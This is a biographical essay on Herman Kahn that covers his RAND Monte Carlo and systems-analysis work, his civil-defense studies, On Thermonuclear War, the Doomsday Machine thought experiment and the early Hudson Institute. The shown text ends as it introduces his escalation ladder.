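# Herman Kahn: his career and work, from RAND physicist to Hudson Institute futurist

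## Physics, random sampling and systems analysis at RAND

Herman Kahn (February 15, 1922 – July 7, 1983) was an American physicist who became one of the best-known nuclear strategists of the Cold War and later forecast the long-range future. From the late 1940s until 1961 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, funded mostly by the US Air Force. He began there with calculations about nuclear particles and later turned to nuclear war, the subject of his most famous book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he worked for the rest of his life.

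Most of Kahn's work concerned subjects that nobody could study by experiment, such as a nuclear war or the next two hundred years. He developed his approach to such questions early, while working on physics problems in which the important event was too rare to wait for.

### From UCLA to Santa Monica

Kahn was born in Bayonne, New Jersey, grew up in the Bronx and moved to Los Angeles after his parents divorced. He interrupted his physics studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to serve in the army during World War II, and worked as a telephone lineman in Burma, away from combat. He then finished his bachelor's degree and began graduate work at the California Institute of Technology. According to Atomic Archive's *Herman Kahn (1922-1983)*, he had to drop out for financial reasons, with a master's degree but no doctorate.

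Samuel Cohen, a college friend and the physicist who later invented the neutron bomb, got Kahn into RAND in 1947 or 1948. Powerbase's *Herman Kahn*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives 1947, while the Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, a biography from the organization he founded, gives only "the late 1940s". A date of 1948 would fit the history of RAND's Physics Division, where Kahn worked, which opened early that year with a staff of three, including Cohen.

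Former RAND staff, whose memories Digby (2001) collected in *Early RAND*, trace the organization to Frank Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company. Collbohm persuaded the Army Air Forces to pay for a civilian group that would help plan future weapons. Project RAND began as a Douglas contract in 1946 and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948, with Collbohm at its head. Ed Barlow, who arrived in December 1948, remembered Collbohm's rule that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, and certainly not what to conclude.

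These are fond recollections, written by alumni for alumni. The Air Force paid nearly all the salaries, so it had influence without giving orders. When Barlow asked in 1960 to work on something other than Air Force problems, Collbohm told him that he could, but that there would be no money to pay him. RAND had gained its first outside sponsor by 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked it to study the weapons' effects. The Physics Division did that work in its own restricted area of the building.

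### Monte Carlo and the hydrogen bomb

Ernie Plesset, who headed the Physics Division for much of this time, had close ties to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and to Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Kahn worked for Plesset, and Atomic Archive lists Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe among the people Kahn worked with on the bomb's development. He did some of this work at the newer weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. His open papers contain little about bombs and focus on the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by running many random trials and averaging the results.

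Suppose a physicist wants to know how much radiation will leak through a shield. A neutron enters, travels some distance and hits an atom. It may then bounce back, stop there, or carry on in a new direction with less energy. The equations for the whole process may be too hard to solve. But someone with a table of random digits, or an electronic computer, can follow one imaginary neutron from collision to collision, use the digits to choose each outcome, and record whether it came out on the far side. After many neutrons, the fraction that came out estimates the leakage.

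A good shield lets almost no neutrons through, so nearly all of the work goes into neutrons that contribute zero to the estimate. The statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials.

Kahn spent several years on ways around this problem. In *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (1953), he and his RAND colleague Andrew Marshall set it within mathematical statistics. *Applications of Monte Carlo* (1956) is a primer for physicists and engineers, whom Kahn warned of its "cookbook" flavor. The most approachable account is *Monte Carlo* (1957), a draft book chapter he wrote with another colleague, Irwin Mann. It lists seven techniques, with importance sampling first.

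Importance sampling means drawing the rare but decisive cases more often than they really occur, then weighting each result to correct for the extra draws. Kahn and Mann explained it with the chance of throwing a total of three with two dice, which is 1 in 18. If both dice are loaded so that one and two each come up twice as often as on fair dice, a total of three comes up four times as often. Counting each of those totals as a quarter keeps the average right, and the percentage error falls by slightly more than half for the same number of throws.

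In general, let *p* be the true probability distribution of some random quantity *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the score for each outcome. The calculator samples from a different distribution *q* and uses the identity

mean of *f*(*x*) under *p* = mean of *f*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) under *q*.

The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight. The identity holds for any *q* that gives a nonzero probability to every outcome that contributes to the result, so the person doing the calculation can choose the *q* that wastes the least effort.

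A one-step version of the shield problem shows how many trials this can save. Suppose the distance a particle travels follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that *p*(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*), and the wall is 6.9 thick. Each trial scores 1 if the particle gets through and 0 if not, so the true average score is *e*^(−6.9), about 1 in 1,000. With plain sampling, *N* trials give a relative standard error of about √(1,000/*N*), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 trials.

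If the distances are instead drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 6.9, about 37% of the particles get through, and each of those scores *p*/*q* = 6.9 · *e*^(−0.855*x*), which is never more than 0.019. The scores still vary, since a particle that barely clears the wall counts for more than one that flies far past it. But the variance of a single trial falls from about 1,000 times the square of the answer to about 9 times. Getting the error down to 10% then takes about 900 trials, roughly 110 times fewer than before.

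Sampling only distances greater than 6.9 would make every trial return exactly the right answer, but the weight needed for each trial would be that same answer. Kahn and Mann noted that a scheme with zero variance always exists, but that designing it takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem. In practice, the person doing the calculation has to guess at a good scheme. For real shields, Kahn and Mann advised favoring collisions that send the particle forward, small energy losses, and long forward jumps, as in the example above. The scheme also has to suit the question, since one tuned to particles that get through the shield gives a very poor estimate of how many bounce back.

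Their second technique, "Russian roulette and splitting", serves a similar purpose when nobody can tell in advance how to bias the sampling. If a particle enters a promising region, the person doing the calculation splits it into several particles, each with a share of the original weight, and follows them all. If it enters an unpromising one, a game of chance usually eliminates it, and any particle that survives carries extra weight to make up for those eliminated. Kahn and Mann credited both the idea and the names to von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

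Kahn and Mann knew of physics problems where a single technique had cut the variance by a factor of up to about a million, which could make an impossible calculation feasible on a modern machine or even with desk calculators. In military problems, such as estimating missile damage to an airfield, the factor was more like 2 to 100. They thought the biggest gains came from using the peculiarities of each problem, so they preferred someone who cared about the problem to someone who cared mainly about statistics.

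In the early 1950s the FBI investigated Kahn over alleged Communist connections. Powerbase, citing Alex Abella's history of RAND, *Soldiers of Reason*, mentions claims about his wife's family and an informant who tied him to a supposed front organization. Abella is also the source of the story that an anonymous accusation led to Kahn losing his clearance for hydrogen-bomb work, which pushed him toward RAND's other projects. The story may well be right, but one book is weak evidence. Kahn kept some connection with the weapons agency, since the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored *Applications of Monte Carlo*.

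### Planning for a war ten years away

By the mid-1950s, Kahn was teaching a different subject, systems analysis. RAND ran a one-week course for selected Air Force audiences called "An Appreciation of Systems Analysis", and he and Mann taught one afternoon of it. They turned the transcript into a long memorandum, *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), intended as the first part of a book, *Military Planning in an Uncertain World*. The Monte Carlo chapter was planned for the second part.

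The third part would open with "Ten Common Pitfalls", which Kahn and Mann said began as a "diatribe" against common practices in their own profession. They softened it, removed the classified and personal examples, and regretted that the result was slightly saccharine. One pitfall was overambition, the failure to limit a study properly. Another was professional bias, which led analysts to think that the central issues were which mathematics to use and how to use the computer. A colleague, Harvey Lynn, satirized the paper in "Nine Helpful Hints", which Kahn and Mann liked enough to plan a chapter around.

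Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the wartime use of scientists to study military operations. Charles Hitch, an economist who also lectured on the course, described it in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955) as an extension of those techniques to broader and longer-range problems. Kahn and Mann compared systems analysis to strategy and operations research to tactics. A wartime analyst had known equipment, a known enemy and a definite objective, and had to find the best way to use the equipment available, such as how many ships to put in a convoy or how high to fly on a bombing run.

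Kahn and Mann give a modest explanation for the analysts' success in the Second World War. The equipment was so new that nobody had much experience with it, so almost any honest and technically competent person could find something useful. By contrast, Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and still a match for most of the ships in the battle. An admiral of that time could learn his trade over a lifetime, and a mathematician would have had little to add.

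They did not think this carried over to systems analysis. Systems analysts have to design a force for contingencies five to fifteen years off, when the equipment doesn't exist yet and the planners may not even agree on what they want it for. Under these conditions, they wrote, "competent, honest people often don't do very well".

Kahn and Mann distinguished three kinds of conclusion an analyst might offer. An intuitive judgment rests on a person's experience and leaves the reasoning hidden, so it is only as good as the person who makes it. A considered opinion lays out its logic, usually in numbers, so that the audience can check it and perhaps reach a different view. A technical fact is something other people can establish for themselves by repeating the experiment or calculation.

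Their example is a general who wants more bombs on target in the next 30 days. The analyst collects technical facts about the crews' skill, the planes' performance and the enemy's defenses. From these he estimates that the general can double the bombs on target if he accepts three times the losses in planes, or triple them if he accepts ten times the losses, give or take 20 or 30%. The general picks the second option because the bombs seem so important to him. This is an intuitive judgment, since he could have said the opposite with the same information, and Kahn and Mann didn't claim it was wrong. In their division of labor, the analyst should supply the numbers, because "a great many more bombs" for "an extremely large number of planes" would give the general nothing to decide with, and he should not pass off his own hunches as analysis.

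### Three kinds of uncertainty

The memorandum works through a toy problem, the design of a strategic air force, in which planes and bombs cost $5 million apiece and the enemy has two airfields. Kahn and Mann insisted that every number was hypothetical, and said they still bore "scars" from an occasion when they had not made this clear enough. They used the problem to train the reader's intuition and, above all, to show why a planner cannot just compute the best answer.

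Part of the reason is the number of combinations, which reaches 32,400 for a single exchange of blows even with only a few options for each side's budget, defenses and tactics. But the deeper problem was uncertainty, which they also divided into three kinds.

Statistical uncertainty, such as whether a particular bomber gets through or where a particular missile lands, is the kind found in fair gambling devices. It makes the calculations longer but raises almost no difficulties of principle, and the Monte Carlo method handles it well.

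Real uncertainty, as Kahn and Mann used the term, comes from ignorance and disagreement. People hold different assumptions about how well a radar will work or how likely war is, and they disagree about whether it matters most to deter a war, win it or limit its damage. An individual can perhaps assign personal probabilities to all this and treat it as a matter of chance, but a group generally can't, because its members will not agree on the numbers. Kahn and Mann proposed "contingency design", which meant looking for a force that does reasonably well under many sets of assumptions rather than the one that does best under a single set.

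The last kind is uncertainty about the enemy's reaction. Kahn and Mann advised planning, at least in a rich country, for an enemy who is bright, knowledgeable and malevolent, while staying ready to take advantage if he turns out to lack any of these qualities. In their toy problem, Red has a total budget of $250 million and strikes first, and Blue has $350 million and strikes back. If Red has to divide its budget between offense and defense first and Blue can see the choice, Blue's retaliation destroys about 65% of Red's force. If Blue has to choose first, the figure is about 50%, even though the weapons are the same. They concluded that who knows what, and when, probably mattered more than the rough approximations in their arithmetic.

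So the skills Kahn brought from physics covered the easiest of the three. For the other two, a study could offer only considered opinions, and some of his colleagues doubted their value. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, had warned inside RAND that such studies might do more harm than good in decisions about airplanes, at least in the conditions of the time. Kahn and Mann believed that the method was meaningfully better than a crystal ball, but conceded that a book like theirs could not demonstrate this.

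### How to convince an opponent

They did have a method, which they called an a fortiori argument, for making progress with people who reject an analyst's assumptions. The analyst grants opponents the assumptions that favor their side and shows that the analyst's own recommendation still wins.

The closing example concerns the defense of an air force against attack. Blue has already spent $30 million each on area defense (interceptors and the like, which can move to meet a threat), local defense around particular targets, and shelters for its planes. It has another $60 million to spend. The analyst wants all of it to go to shelters, which is System A. The advocates of System B would put it all into local defense, those of System D would put it all into area defense, and those of System C would split it between the two. On the analyst's own assumptions, these percentages of the force survive:

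| Enemy attack | A (shelters) | B (local) | C (split) | D (area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66 | 58 | 65 | 68 |
| Medium | 38 | 28 | 34 | 32 |
| Large | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Anyone who believes these numbers will probably choose A, because D is two points better in the small attack but does very badly in the large one. The advocates of D don't believe the numbers. They think area defense works 10% better than the analyst says and shelters work 10% worse, and they suppose that this is why they prefer D.

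The analyst therefore repeats the comparison on the terms of D's supporters, counting each dollar of area defense as $1.10 and each dollar of shelter as 90 cents. D now leads by about 70 to 65 in the small attack but still trails by about 7 to 21 in the large one. Even if D's supporters are right about the equipment, their system gives up two-thirds of what A would save in the large attack in exchange for five points in the small one. The analyst only has to persuade them that they cannot rule out a large attack, not that one is likely, and that insuring against it is worth giving up about 7% of their performance in the small attack (five points out of 70).

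The others are easier to rule out with the same exercise. Under B's own assumptions, B does worse than A in every attack. C does about as well as A in the two lighter attacks but has little protection against the heavy one.

Kahn and Mann admitted that a supporter of D could accept every number and still prefer D if he thought the heavier attacks too improbable to consider. He could even allow some chance of a large attack. If the medium attack is left aside and every surviving plane is valued equally, then on D's assumptions more planes survive on average under A only when the chance of a large attack is more than 5 in 19, or about 26%. Below that, the case for A depends on the idea that losing nearly everything is worse than the plane count suggests. That is reasonable for an air force whose job is to retaliate, but it is a judgment about objectives, and no concession on radar performance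 will settle it. If the analyst can neither make this case to a supporter of D nor show that D's estimates are wrong, Kahn and Mann wrote, then "we just cannot convince him". They added that the analyst might be the one in error.

When an opponent's assumptions reverse the ranking, the analyst falls back on a break-even analysis. The analyst works out how good area defense would have to be for D to match A in the large attack, then asks whether the audience believes the equipment could be that good. Kahn and Mann thought that skill with these two devices, more than anything else, separated professionals from amateurs. They recommended doing a study in two stages, first finding out what one wants to recommend and then producing the evidence to persuade a hostile but intelligent audience. Done well, they said, this could convince people of even "extremely unpalatable conclusions".

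An a fortiori argument could presumably make mistaken conclusions persuasive too, because it concedes values within a model but does not test the model itself. Kahn and Mann's own model assumed that Blue's bombs would survive an attack, which they called a typical weakness of such work. A concession of 10% is also generous only if the starting figure is sound. In *profits of fear*, an essay by Charles Platt published by Boing Boing, Cohen recalled one of Kahn's influential papers, on a Soviet surprise attack against American air bases. He thought its figures for bombing accuracy were guesswork and that Kahn had made up its estimates of bomb damage. Cohen, an old friend of Kahn's, was speaking from memory, and he suspected that Kahn had wanted effect and notoriety. If he was right about the figures, conceding favorable assumptions to the other side would not have made the result sound.

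## Nuclear strategy, the lecture tours and On Thermonuclear War

In 1957 Kahn began studying how much of the United States would be left after a nuclear war, and how far preparations could change the answer. There was even less evidence on this than on the defense of an air force. He led a RAND team of about 20 people from various fields, who spent an average of four months each on civil defense, meaning shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and plans for recovery. RAND published their results in 1958 as *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense*. RAND paid for the work itself. The Air Force had little reason to fund it, since spending on shelters might reduce spending on bombers.

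The team hoped civil defense might leave enough people, industry and institutions for the United States to survive as a nation after a military victory. They also hoped it might give the government more freedom of action in peacetime, since a country that could survive a war could take a harder line in a crisis. Kahn later built much of his theory of deterrence on this second idea.

He presented the findings to Congress in June 1959, and his testimony appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He said a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but a limited one. He had high confidence that moderate civil defense and reasonable military programs would protect about half the population from a surprise attack in the 1960s, medium confidence for another quarter and low confidence for the last quarter. He said the economy could return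 to about half its prewar level within a year and recover fully in 5 to 15 years.

In a companion memorandum, *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) asked the government for about $500 million. The version he gave Congress put $150 million into finding existing buildings that would keep out fallout (the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion) and stocking them with radios, buckets for toilets and perhaps candy bars. Another $100 million would buy radiation meters. Evacuation and decontamination would get $75 million, part of it for a paid, part-time corps of 200,000 people, and the early design of shelters would get another $75 million. The rest would go to research, education and prototypes, including one family shelter for every 20,000 people, so that every town had a model to copy.

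Less than $200 million of the total was for research and planning, about what it cost to develop an interceptor aircraft. Kahn opposed any decision on a shelter program costing billions until researchers had done that work. He openly acknowledged that his figures were "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He would defend them as a citizen and taxpayer, but as an analyst he had to concede that the documentation was incomplete.

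### From briefing to book

In January 1959 Kahn took leave from RAND and moved to the Center of International Studies at Princeton University. By then he had a set of three lectures on thermonuclear war. He lectured for 12 hours at Princeton, according to *Herman Kahn: Public Nuclear Strategy 50 Years Later*, a compendium for the Hudson Institute by its trustee John Wohlstetter (2010). A New York version took about 7 hours, plus 4 hours of discussion. Its audience of experts included a member of the Joint Committee and several of the committee's staff. Kahn also briefed generals and, according to The New York Review of Books, spoke to ladies' clubs.

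Kahn lectured from charts, and the outlines he gave Congress are mostly lists. He divided a nuclear war into eight phases, from the programs that precede it to its genetic effects. The last lecture covered eight world wars, two real and six imaginary, each a technological revolution ahead of the one before. He set the eighth in 1973 and subtitled it "Fourteen years of progress (or 50,000 buttons)".

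Kahn was funny, and he talked so fast that the chairman of the hearings asked him to slow down. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose biography of Kahn is the subject of the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), writes that he was the only nuclear strategist who could have made a comfortable living as a stand-up comedian. When two members of Congress objected to the term "sunshine unit" for a measure of radioactive contamination, Kahn declined to join in, saying that he dealt in a number of controversial subjects but tried to keep the number down.

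He also told the committee that he would have liked to restrict the first round of debate to about 10,000 people, so that experts could settle the technical arguments before they reached the headlines. He conceded that this was not quite possible, or even desirable, in a democracy. The next year Princeton University Press published the lectures, much expanded, as *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a 651-page book. Wohlstetter puts its sales at 30,000 copies but does not specify the period or the editions. The American Conservative calls it a best-seller but gives no figure.

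### Three kinds of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected cost too high for the one who would commit it. Kahn thought that people ran together several tasks under this word. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, a paper that also came out as a Senate document, separated three of them:

- **Type I** deters a direct attack on the United States.
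- **Type II** uses the threat of a strategic strike to deter extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
- **Type III** deters lesser acts with limited responses, military or otherwise, that make them unprofitable.

Type I deterrence depends on a second strike, which is retaliation by the nuclear forces that survive an enemy's first attack. A Soviet planner would assume that his side struck first and that the Americans retaliated with a damaged force against alerted air defenses and perhaps empty cities. American civil defense adds little to this type of deterrence, as Kahn admitted, because both sides would fight a short war with the weapons they already had.

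Type II deterrence applies when the Soviet Union has done something intolerable without attacking the United States, and the Americans must decide whether to start the war by striking first. Kahn pointed out that Britain had faced this decision in 1914 and 1939, and had declared war on Germany both times. Roughly speaking, the threat is credible if the damaged Soviet forces could still kill fewer Americans than the United States would accept losing. Kahn reported that Europeans put the acceptable number between 2 and 20 million. Shelters and evacuation reduce the number the Soviets could kill.

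In a 1960 article for *Air Force* magazine, Kahn imagined a new crisis over Berlin. The Soviets gradually squeeze the city. The United States has an excellent second-strike capability but has done nothing for Type II deterrence and very little to prepare for limited war. American negotiators hint at a violent response but can't make a specific threat, because none would be believable. The Soviets reply that they will kill any soldiers the Americans send, burn any tanks, and answer an all-out war with rockets on American cities. Kahn expected the United States to accept a face-saving way of losing Berlin.

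Kahn told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that if the United States could move its city population to improvised shelter within a day, it might do so in such a crisis to persuade the Soviets to back down. The Soviets would see a country that could strike first and survive their retaliation. If they pressed on anyway, the United States might decide that war was less risky than giving way.

The Berlin article also contains a less violent threat. If the city fell, the shock might lead the United States to double its defense spending to about $100 billion a year, and the Soviets would lose more from that than they gained by taking Berlin. This threat is closer to Type III, and Kahn worried that American leaders might not realize they could make it.

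Kahn knew that evacuation also looks like preparation for an attack. He said that such maneuvers strain Type I deterrence, so the United States would need more of it, which meant forces able to survive a Soviet strike. But protecting American forces solves only half of the problem. A credible American first strike has to destroy much of the Soviet force on the ground, and a Soviet government that expects this has a reason to use its force early. Kahn himself wrote elsewhere that if both sides were vulnerable to a first strike, a minor crisis or an accident could start a war, yet his remedy for Berlin required the Soviet force to be vulnerable.

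### Tragic but distinguishable

All of this assumes that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and Kahn thought that most people refused to accept this. He told Congress about a statement by 52 Nobel laureates, who had warned that nations unwilling to renounce force would "cease to exist". He objected that they had not written about degrees of damage. *On Thermonuclear War* has a table of degrees, under the heading "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

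| American dead | Years of economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row leaves few survivors. Below the table, Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He answered that most of them, and their descendants, could still lead normal and happy lives. He also wanted planners to see that moving up a row mattered a great deal, even though every row was horrific. A sympathetic Hoover Institution account summarizes the book's point as "disasters come in very different sizes".

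The right-hand column depends partly on what people would be willing to eat. Fallout contains strontium-90, which passes from grass to cows to milk and collects in bone, where it can cause cancer. Kahn told the committee that peacetime limits would not suit a postwar country, and sketched a system for grading food. Grade A, with the least strontium, would go to children and pregnant women. Grade B, about ten times as contaminated, would be expensive and open to everyone. Grade C, ten times as contaminated as B, would be cheap. Grade D, ten times as contaminated as C, would be restricted to people over 40 or 50, because bone cancer takes 20 or 30 years to develop and they would probably die of something else first.

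Kahn said that he was not a doctor and offered the grades only for discussion. He guessed that a diet of grade C food would shorten an adult's life expectancy by less than a year. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission had asked him how much more B food would cost than C food. Kahn replied that the difference would be about 5 or 10 cents a quart. The official thought it would have to be at least $50. Kahn told the committee that if the official was right, the country would not recover very quickly, because it would either go short of food or use labor to produce food when that labor should go into rebuilding.

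To study reconstruction, Kahn's team divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 or 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a lot of wealth. Even if the A country were destroyed, he argued, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years. He cited as evidence the Soviet Union, which said it had lost a third of its wealth in World War II and which he believed had recovered by 1951.

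To recover in six years from a one-third loss, the Soviet Union needed growth of about 7% a year. Kahn forecast that the United States would be at half its prewar level after one year and back to the full level after 5 to 15 years, which would require annual growth of between 5% and 19% after the first year. The slower end of that range is in line with the Soviet recovery, but the faster end is far above it, and the Soviets did not have to rebuild amid fallout.

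### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn's best-known invention is a hypothetical device from a chapter that *Air Force* magazine abridged in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. He asked readers to assume that, for about $10 billion, someone could build a machine whose only function is to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected by a computer to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

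Elsewhere in the chapter Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The machine is obviously frightening, and it is inexorable because no president has to find the nerve to retaliate. It should persuade Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, because ordering an attack would mean killing himself and his whole population. Its hypothetical price was about a fifth of Kahn's figure for annual U.S. defense spending. The physicist W. H. Clark later argued, according to Time's *Science* column, that bombs close to such a machine would be inexpensive and simple. The machine meets the accident requirement only with a condition, because a coding error could end the world.

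Kahn argued that the Doomsday Machine was too hard to control. Any deterrent can break down, and a breakdown of this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Having a person control the trigger would not solve the problem, since no government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals such power over everyone else. He thought that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine.

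Using the machine to deter lesser provocations would make it worse. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and write their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side to have a machine.

Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to caricature a real policy, although many people came to believe, wrongly, that he advocated building one. If deterrence is all that matters, and nobody need consider what happens when it fails, the machine is close to ideal. Anyone who recoils from it must therefore admit that something else matters. His target was what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which each side automatically destroys the other if Type I deterrence fails. He considered it a milder case of the same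 mistake, but more dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. He wrote that he used to worry that some colonel would issue a formal requirement for a Doomsday Machine, but that everyone he asked had rejected the idea.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the device famous. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, writes in an excerpt published by WTTW that Kubrick discussed it with Kahn and took its name and concept from him. In the film, the Soviets have built the machine but not announced it when a rogue American commander sends his bombers, so it fails to deter him.

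### The critics and Kahn's reply

The most famous attack on the book came from James R. Newman in *Scientific American*. He asked whether Herman Kahn really existed, since nobody could think or write like this, and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Other opponents of nuclear weapons found the book useful. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is usually counted among the pacifists who thought Kahn had unintentionally made a case for disarmament. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the editor Norman Podhoretz as saying that he would sooner send a skeptic to Kahn than to the pacifists to learn that the balance of terror offered no security.

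People at RAND complained that Kahn had borrowed his colleagues' ideas. He told Congress that many of his points came from joint work, and in the book he credited the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter with the phrase "U.S.-preferred attacks", meaning the convenient attacks that American planners liked to assume. These acknowledgments don't establish whether he credited everyone he should have.

Kahn answered his critics in *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962). He compared nuclear war to forced prostitution in Victorian England, which had lasted so long partly because respectable people would not discuss it. He was tempted to ask those who disliked the icy rationality of places like RAND whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

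This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject should be left alone, but a weaker one to the charge that Kahn's recommendations would make war more likely. Under Type II deterrence, the United States prepares to survive a war partly so that it can credibly threaten to start one. Kahn presented this as an advantage, arguing that civil defense would make a strong foreign policy more "rational" by lowering its immediate risks. A reader who has thought hard about nuclear war could still object to lowering those risks for governments.

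### How much the recovery estimates could bear

A more damaging objection is that nobody knew enough to estimate how many years recovery would take. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Kahn. When he described how the B country would rebuild the A country, he added, "we have no faith in that calculation". He said nobody knew how to make it, or whether the result was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

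His team had also studied the problems one at a time. They believed that the country could handle the fallout, rebuild its largest cities, or carry on after the death of a third of its people if it faced only one of these problems, but they had never examined what would happen if everything came at once. Kahn believed, "moderately strongly", that the interactions would not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain that they would matter in a larger one. He also said that damage calculations were more likely to be too low than too high, because they leave out whatever the analyst has overlooked.

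The strontium problem shows how far off such an estimate could be. Kahn said that without data from nuclear tests, scientists would probably have overestimated the amount reaching human bone about tenfold. A cautious planner would have added another factor of ten for safety, and experts would have been discussing the end of American agriculture instead of grades of milk. "We were just lucky," he told the committee. He did not know how many of the other numbers would have changed as much if someone had measured them.

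Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) returned to the subject in its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which concluded that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after the war ended, and that the effects nobody could calculate in advance were at least as important as those analysts tried to quantify. Arsenals had grown a great deal since 1959, and Kahn had never claimed to know whether the country could survive a war 30 years in the future, so OTA did not refute his estimate for the early 1960s. But its point about incalculable effects applies to any large attack, including the ones he studied.

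The uncertainty weakens some of his conclusions more than others. Kahn thought that measures costing perhaps $300 million might save 20 to 50 million lives in a war. Even if there were only one chance in a thousand that a war would come and that the measures would then save 20 million people, the expected saving would be 20,000 lives, at $15,000 each. The program could therefore be worthwhile as insurance even if the estimates were very wrong, provided that it did not itself make war more likely.

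Type II deterrence requires much more. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war over Berlin would have to be fairly sure the country would recover from it, and the Soviets would have to believe he was sure. He could not get that confidence from a ten-year estimate that its own author had no faith in.

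## The Hudson Institute and the escalation ladder

Kahn resigned from RAND in 1961, after the uproar over *On Thermonuclear War*. He wanted to work somewhere with less hierarchy and bureaucracy. On July 20 he founded the Hudson Institute with Max Singer, a young lawyer he knew from RAND, and Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York attorney who advised Governor Nelson Rockefeller. They set it up in the woods near New York City, in Croton-on-Hudson, where Kahn was living.

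The timing was good, because an executive order of the same date led to a new Office of Civil Defense in the Pentagon, which gave Hudson a $503,286 contract in November. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted $5.7 million in Hudson contracts through fiscal year 1966. About 90% of that money came from the government, and the Office of Civil Defense alone provided 30%. Unlike RAND, which had depended on the Air Force, Hudson depended on at least six agencies.

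### How the institute worked

Kahn kept the staff small and hired people whose interests went well beyond their training. William Schneider, who arrived as an economist in 1968 and ended up in defense work, recalled some of them in *The Centenary of Herman Kahn* (Hudson Institute, 2022), the transcript of a commemorative event and so a friendly account. Frank Armbruster, a former railroad fireman, had finished a master's thesis on the Trans-Siberian Railway in the spring of 1950, just before the Korean War drew American intelligence's interest to the line. The day Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Kahn called the whole staff together to argue about it.

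The outside consultants included the sociologist Daniel Bell, the novelist Ralph Ellison and the French philosopher Raymond Aron. Kahn and his colleagues adopted Aron's phrase "nuclear incredulity", meaning the common inability to believe that anyone will ever use nuclear weapons.

Customers wanted Kahn most of all. The Office of Civil Defense awarded several of its contracts to get his expertise, and he was at his best in briefings, which by his own account lasted from two hours to three days. But the contracts also called for written reports. *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965), written under the first contract with Kahn as one of its four authors, argued that planners worried too much about a massive surprise attack. The United States would soon have at least 1,500 long-range missiles in protected silos and submarines. In most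 war games the Soviet player did not shoot at them, because he would use up more missiles than he destroyed.

They thought a nuclear attack was more likely to follow an intense crisis, with hours, days or weeks of warning, and to begin with limited strikes. This was the cheapest case to prepare for and the most neglected. They therefore recommended programs the country could expand quickly once a crisis began.

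In 1968 the General Accounting Office reviewed three later contracts, worth about $600,000 together. The Office of Civil Defense considered seven of the 11 reports Hudson had delivered under them either less useful than expected or in need of major revision. One official called a draft "a rehash of old, if not tired, ideas". The stated goal of another draft was to show the importance of peacetime preparations for managing crisis programs, and the reviewer commented, "Such a goal has long been achieved." The auditors put much of the blame on the Office of Civil Defense, which had written vague contracts and skipped progress meetings that its own rules required. Officials there also said Hudson's earlier work had been very good.

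Kahn replied that sponsors should judge speculative research by its "batting average", and should get suspicious if the average was too high. He added that people who run a program often react badly to research that comments on it. Both points are fair, but they apply only to the two of the seven reports that the reviewer found stimulating but of no immediate use. The reviewer called the other five stale, thin or poorly supported, and taking more risks does not excuse those faults.

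### Forty-four rungs

Kahn published a 16-rung escalation ladder in 1962 and extended it to 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965), using material from his briefings to military and civilian experts. He had in mind a limited conflict that either side could usually win by trying harder, as long as the other side did not do the same. He thought each side holds back mainly because it fears the other's reaction, not because of the extra effort itself. He called this a "competition in risk-taking".

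The ladder puts the possible steps in order, from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyist page that reproduces long extracts from the book, gives the rungs in seven groups. A threshold separates each group from the one below:

| Rungs | Group | Example | Threshold below the group |
|---|---|---|---|
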